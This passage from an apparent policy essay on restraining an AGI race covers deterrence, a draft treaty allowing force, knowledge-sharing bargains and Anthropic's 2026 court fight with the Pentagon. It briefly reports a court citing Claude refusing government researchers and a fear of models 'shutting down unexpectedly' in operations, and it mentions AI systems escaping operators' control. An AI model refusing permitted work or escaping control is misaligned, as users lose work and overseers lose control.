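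A defender of MAIM can reasonably argue that deterrence does not need certainty. A company or ministry might hesitate to spend $100 billion on a project if it saw a one-in-three chance that a rival would wreck it. But a state convinced that the project would make it supreme might accept that risk, and could reduce it by hiding its work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from the same argument but treats the motive to stop a rival as a reason to expect war.

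The history of nuclear weapons gives some evidence on whether states would attack. The United States did not bomb the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites, but President Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

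This record suggests that MAIM would work better against smaller states than between the United States and China, the rivals that matter most. The record is not conclusive, because American leaders could tolerate a Soviet or Chinese bomb as long as they had bombs too, but might take more risks to stop an AI project they expected to make their weapons useless.

### A treaty that permits force

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would turn the threat of attack into an agreed procedure. Its limits, including a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, apply to governments as well as companies.

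| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe, such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model built before the treaty, above 10^23 operations | Banned |

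The treaty would presume that any unauthorized training above these limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would only need to prove the size of the run. If a defence ministry secretly trained a translation model with twice the permitted computation, other states could treat it as a threat to everyone's survival. This rule avoids long arguments about intentions, but it could justify a severe response to a fairly harmless breach.

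The response would normally begin with a complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then order an inspection of the suspected site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

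Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

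These procedures would work least well against the two countries on the Council, China and the United States. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not make an accused member stand aside, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Each could still take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if it had "credible evidence" of a violation. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly.

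Between the United States and China, the treaty would therefore fall back on the threats described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. It would give both sides the same inspection data and a numerical limit agreed in advance, making misunderstandings less likely than in an informal standoff. But it would also require a government whose data centres had just been bombed to keep its promise not to retaliate, despite a strong motive to break it.

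The treaty would be even harsher on countries that never joined. They could not own large groups of AI chips or the equipment to make them, members would restrict exports to them, and any member could use force if they appeared to be building superintelligence. Members could agree not to object to such an attack, but they could not remove a non-member's right under the UN Charter to be free from armed attack. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments reject any right to strike long before an attack is imminent, so a country attacked only for training a model would have a strong legal complaint.

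Leaving the treaty would be nearly as difficult as staying out. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, transfer its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to approved control or make them unusable. Members could still attack it later if it resumed dangerous work. These terms would prevent a government from using withdrawal as a legal route to a breakout, but they would also make the treaty much less attractive to a great power. Finland faced a smaller version of this choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded islands to protect Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns were reluctant partly because ceding the islands would have strengthened Stalin for his next demand. A state that surrendered its chips would likewise be less able to resist its rivals' later demands.

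Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty and that it could fail even if they did. Finding secret violations would not stop a state from breaking the rules openly. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a violator might break out before others could act. If states dismantled both the chips and the factories, a breakout might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of its existing AI models. Leaders who suspected a hidden project might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. The draft's historical examples, such as the 1922 naval treaty, are meant to show that its methods are politically possible, not that they would succeed.

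Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each have a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips. Chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running, or countries could put their data centres in a third state that could seize them. These safeguards would address the commitment problem more directly, because they give other states power over a potential violator before it breaks its promise.

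They would also create new weaknesses. A state that secretly removed the switches from some of its own chips could turn off its rival's chips and race alone. Requiring regular approval from every country to keep a chip running would reduce this danger, but any country could then shut down another's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out of the race

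A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Stafford and Trager model a similar pact for research, in which a laggard gives up one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

Money would be simpler, but it runs into the commitment problem. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. For example, if a laggard six months behind stopped in return for annual payments, two years later it would be two and a half years behind, and the leader would no longer need to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it will refuse the deal.

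If the leader instead shares enough knowledge to keep the laggard about six months behind, the laggard can always resume racing if the sharing stops, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep to the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even when neither side can observe the other's behaviour perfectly. These deals also save effort, because the laggard does not have to repeat the leader's discoveries or mistakes.

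Whether the rivals can reach a deal depends on the gap between them and the rewards of the race. When ordinary advances along the way bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind to stay out. When those advances are more valuable and winning also matters a great deal, the leader wants a deal only if the laggard is close enough. But if the laggard is too close, its own chance of winning may be worth more than anything the leader offers.

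Stafford and Trager compare their model with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build the weapons, but only nine have. Security guarantees from allies also explain part of this, and some scholars think civilian help made weapons easier to build. Stafford and Trager say such help encouraged Ukraine, among other countries, to give up nuclear weapons. Russia also promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but broke that promise in 2014. Ukraine could not quickly rebuild an arsenal in response, which supports Stafford and Trager's emphasis on preserving the laggard's threat.

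This bargain would be difficult to apply to AGI. The leader has to share knowledge useful enough to keep its rival close behind, but that knowledge would also help the rival build AGI if it cheated. Sharing a finished medical model would be safer but would do little to preserve the rival's ability to resume racing. After a breach, the leader could stop sharing knowledge but could not take back what it had already shared.

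Under the bargain alone, the leader could continue towards AGI without a competitor. This might still reduce the danger, since the leader would be under less pressure to neglect safety. But the laggard would have to trust the leader near the end of the race, when the laggard's threat to resume would soon be ineffective. A deal that also limited the leader's research would address this problem, but it would need much better inspections.

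American policy currently favors the opposite approach. If Washington wanted to test the idea without giving up much, it could begin by sharing methods for preventing AI systems from escaping their operators' control. China would benefit from these methods even if it distrusted American intentions, and the United States would be safer if China used them.

### An AI cartel

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose another use of rewards. To get AI out of the "dead zone" of arms control, they suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols.

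Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments could pay more for products that met the standards, help pay for compliance, and bar holdouts from valuable markets. Exclusion would be a penalty the cartel could impose quickly and without violence, and it would not require every country to sign a treaty first.

The scheme is better suited to weapons and other finished products than to AGI. The same general model can write advertisements and plan air strikes, so a label applied when it leaves the developer may be a poor guide to how its owner will use it. Separate military hardware would help inspectors find a defence ministry's data centres, but the ministry could still train AGI in them unless the cartel also limited training.

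The penalty would also be much weaker against a government than against a company. A developer shut out of the American market could lose most of its revenue, but the Pentagon does not sell its models. If the Pentagon ignored the standards, the other members could refuse to supply it, and American suppliers would then have to choose between the cartel's rules and their government's orders.

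## Whether a private body can constrain a government

In 2026 Anthropic faced this kind of choice, between its own rules and its government's demands. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what a private body can do to a state, but it is easy to misread because "constrain" can mean three things. A private body delays a government if the government gets what it wants later than it otherwise would. It burdens the government if the government must spend more, accept lower quality or face more political trouble. It stops the government only if the government goes without what it wants for as long as the refusal lasts.

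The effect of a company's refusal to sell to the armed forces depends mostly on the government's next-best option. Suppose the company's model is four months ahead of the best one a rival will sell. The refusal then leaves the armed forces four months behind where they would have been, and the gap stays the same if both companies improve at the same pace. If the rival charges $50 million more, the government also pays that difference. The refusal prevents the military work only if neither a rival nor the armed forces can do it.

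| Lever | What it can do to a government | How the government can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to supply | Delay it, or stop it if nobody else can do the work | Buy elsewhere, compel the supplier by law, or build its own |
| Contract terms | Restrict how it uses what it buys | Insist on other terms and exclude suppliers that reject them |
| Certification | Raise its costs, if allies or contractors insist on a certificate | Ignore the certificate or issue its own |
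| Publicity | Raise its political costs | Classify the work, or accuse the critic of disloyalty |
| Litigation | Delay it, or cancel an unlawful act | Appeal, or act again under another statute |

Certification is probably the weakest of these ways to constrain a government. A hospital may need a certified model to satisfy its insurer, but few people can require an army to use one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

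American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk before the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical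 means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

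On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to serve the Pentagon without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks.

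Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March under two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
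| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

The government told the San Francisco court that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to secretly alter a future version of Claude to suit its own moral views. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms in silence. Lin did not believe this. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment, which warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model while it defended the designation.

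Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an adversary under the statute. Once the Pentagon had installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tested every new version before use. But the ruling gave Anthropic no say in what the military did, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

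The other designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it because the judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same three judges decided the case in September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

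Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. He also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, a permissible reason, and not for its advocacy.

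Henderson thought that this statute, like the other one, requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In her view, "manipulate", at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, did not cover a supplier's open safety policy. Her reading has the advantage of limiting the statute. Almost every manufacturer decides what its product will not do, so on the majority's reading a truck with a speed limiter might count as manipulated. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company that would not send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute says "an adversary", and presumably meant the change to matter.

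The two courts also drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also cited Anthropic's doubts about a military operation, which press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin found that the "doubts" were one executive's comment to a software vendor, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

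On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company could keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted by MeriTalk). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would grant it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three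 major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, it threatens some restraint agreements more than others. A pact that required companies to train their models to refuse to do AI research would be close to what the majority called manipulation. A company that declined to train a larger model would not change anything the Pentagon already had, so this statute would probably not apply.

### What the refusal achieved

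When the United States attacked Iran soon after the February orders, Claude was by several accounts still the main AI tool at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that officers used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, and that it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. This did not breach the orders, which gave the military six months to stop using Claude, but it shows that a supplier can withhold little once a military runs its model as an operator.

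Anthropic's refusal therefore caused little delay. The Pentagon had a willing supplier the same day, and it kept using Claude while its staff installed the replacements. It did not get Claude for all lawful uses, but it has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). If that is true, the limits did not block anything it was planning.

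The refusal did burden the government. Officials had to replace a working system during a war, contractors had to rebuild products that relied on Claude, and government lawyers had to defend two lawsuits. The former officials add that excluding Anthropic could leave the government without access to Mythos.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement. Lin's injunction prevented much of that loss. The Justice Department also retreated from Hegseth's claim that contractors could do no business with Anthropic, conceding that they could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley. Even so, another supplier thinking of refusing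 would have to expect a public attack from the president and months of litigation.

Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic's refusal stopped the government from doing anything. However, this is weak evidence about a pause in development because Anthropic never tried to withhold better models. It offered the Pentagon its technology on slightly narrower terms than its competitors did.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

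The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth also threatened to use in February, lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, and the government can ask a court to order compliance.

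The law fits some demands on an AI company better than others.

| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers, on the usual terms | Close to the Act's ordinary use |
| Give the Pentagon chips or time in a data centre | Plausible, though the president must make special findings before he controls a whole civilian market |
| Supply an existing model without the usual limits on its use | Disputed, because current regulations let a supplier reject a buyer that will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale" |
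| Train a new model that lacks certain refusals | More doubtful, because the regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply |
| Hand over the model's weights | Untested |

The protections in the third and fourth rows come from regulations, which the executive branch could try to rewrite. A constitutional protection would be harder to remove. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) argues that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models to give the Pentagon what it wanted, and that the government cannot force it to. The argument relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. A court might accept this, since Anthropic shapes how Claude responds to moral questions. But it might see a military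 model as more a product than speech, particularly in wartime.

Two other limits are firmer. A president would need authority from Congress to seize a laboratory outright, because the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman when he seized the steel mills without it in 1952. The Act also does not let the president force anyone to accept an employment contract. The president might be able to order a company to train a model, but could not use this power to stop its engineers from resigning.

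Hegseth did not carry out this threat. Lin noted that it was inconsistent with the designation, since the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the designation implied that it was a danger to it. Hegseth also had little need to compel Anthropic when other companies were willing to sell. A government has most reason to use the Act when it has no other supplier, which is also when a refusal would otherwise be most effective.

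### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use AI to identify people and objects in drone footage, and Google joined the work. After the contract became public in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and roughly a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

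Google's employees constrained their company, but the Pentagon found other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's exit may have delayed the project and deprived it of some talented engineers, but did not stop it. Central Command was using Anthropic's Claude inside Palantir's version of Maven when it struck Iran, so Anthropic, which kept limits on military use, had become a supplier to the project that Google left.

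The victory inside Google did not last either. The company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. About 600 employees signed a new letter in 2026, but Google went ahead with its Pentagon work anyway. thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the government had too much leverage over the company, and that employees would have mattered only if they had been willing to strike or quit.

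Frontier developers may have more power than Project Maven suggests, because far fewer companies can train a frontier model than could build software to recognize objects in video. But in 2026 there were still enough frontier developers for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists had more success in restraining one another. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The committee feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or genes from tumour viruses might escape. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The next year the US National Institutes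 of Health required its grant recipients to follow a version of these rules.

The moratorium was easier to keep than a pause in AI would be. It lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, and hardly anyone was yet making money from the technology. Scientists also build their reputations by publishing, so researchers who did a forbidden experiment could claim credit only by admitting what they had done.

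None of this applied to a secret weapons laboratory. The organizers of the Asilomar meeting left biological warfare off the agenda. The United States had already given up its offensive programme and is not known to have had a military recombinant DNA project for the moratorium to interrupt. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. The moratorium did not noticeably delay that work. The moratorium is good evidence that a profession can pause voluntarily, but it gives no reason to think a military will join.

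### When a refusal would bind

A company's refusal to work for a government would constrain that government only if it had no other supplier. If several companies could do the work, all of them would have to refuse together. The courts would also have to protect them from being forced to do the work or punished for refusing.

The first condition depends on where the refusal occurs in the supply chain. The Pentagon can choose among several frontier developers, but nearly all of them need chips from TSMC, which in turn needs ASML's machines. A refusal by either company would be much harder to get around than a refusal by one developer, and largely beyond the reach of the Defense Production Act, since neither company is American. But both companies depend on their own governments, which depend on the United States for defence. They would be unlikely to hold out against the Pentagon unless those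 governments supported them, in which case the constraint would come from a state rather than a private body.

If several companies can supply a government, a joint refusal fails if even one of them agrees to do so. Suppose there are nine suppliers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all nine refuse is 39 per cent. With four suppliers, it would be 66 per cent. An SRO could improve these odds by making each company's refusal depend on the others, but this would expose its members to antitrust law.

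A joint refusal to work for a government can succeed, but the state can respond with an antitrust case. In 1983, about 100 Washington lawyers who regularly defended poor clients at public expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city could not quickly find enough other lawyers and gave in within about two weeks. The FTC then brought an antitrust case, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal per se, even though its target was a government. AI companies could argue that they were acting for safety rather than higher prices, but engineers who defended an agreement on safety grounds lost in 1978. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor agreements among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims, but no president is likely to sponsor a boycott of the Pentagon.

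Courts also offer uncertain protection. Anthropic won on one statute and lost on the other, and the government needed only one of them to exclude Claude from Pentagon work. Judges defer to the executive most during a war, when a military is also least willing to accept a refusal. Even if a company won completely in court, the government could still hire the company's engineers and start its own programme. That would take time, so a joint refusal by every frontier developer might delay a military by a year or more. But it might also persuade a government that it can no longer rely on companies.

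### Worley's division of labour

Worley proposed that an SRO deal with companies and universities while an intergovernmental organization changed the incentives of states. The record supports his reason for wanting both, since neither Anthropic nor Google's employees could stop the Pentagon, and Berg's committee had no effect on Soviet weapons laboratories. Worley is also right that a private body can act faster, as Berg's committee did not have to wait for a treaty.

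The nuclear industry already divides the work roughly this way. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act if the owner ignores the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But it does not police the military programmes of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes those countries as nuclear-weapon states. A similar arrangement for AI, with the same exemption, would not cover the militaries most able to join the race.

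Worley's plan also leaves a gap when a company works for the state, for example by training a model for the Pentagon. The SRO would have rules for the company but no power over the Pentagon, and the intergovernmental organization would deal with the Pentagon but might have no authority over the company, so each body could leave the case to the other.

Governments could close this gap by promising in their treaty not to order, buy or reward work that the SRO forbids its members to do. They could also promise not to exclude a company from contracts for keeping to the agreed limit, a protection Anthropic did not have. The SRO could then help to check that governments comply, because its inspectors would be among the first to notice a member's engineers and chips moving to a military project. With these changes, the division of labour makes sense, but the SRO's power over military work would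 come entirely from the treaty. Until governments sign one, the SRO could slow the companies, warn the public and perhaps make a military programme more expensive.

### Whether companies should have this power

The democratic objection is that a private body should not constrain an elected government, even if it can. Voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions about defence, but not the head of a company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business",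 but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while reserving control over how the military may lawfully use it.

The usual reply is that a supplier can refuse to sell without overruling the buyer. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic, which had offered to help it do so. Citizens of a democracy may generally decline to work for the government, and officials who punish them for explaining why make it harder for voters to judge the policy. Hegseth, not Congress, required suppliers to accept all lawful uses, so a company that resisted those contract terms was not defying the legislature.

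This reply is convincing for Anthropic, but it relies on the government being free to buy elsewhere. If every frontier developer refused together, the government would have no other supplier, and the companies would have a veto. The democratic objection therefore becomes stronger as private bodies become more able to stop a government.

A defender of joint refusal could answer that building AGI is no more democratic than declining to build it. Nobody voted for the companies to start the race, and a disaster would also harm people in countries that have no vote in American elections. This is a fair point against companies that claim a right to race, but it does not give companies the right to decide for everyone else. A refusal is easier to defend if it is public, limited in time, and leaves the final decision to a legislature. Berg's committee came close to this when it asked for a pause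 of uncertain length but tied it to a meeting within a year, and a public agency then took over the rules. AI companies could refuse to train larger models for a few months while Congress decided whether to set a limit, and accept its decision if it declined.
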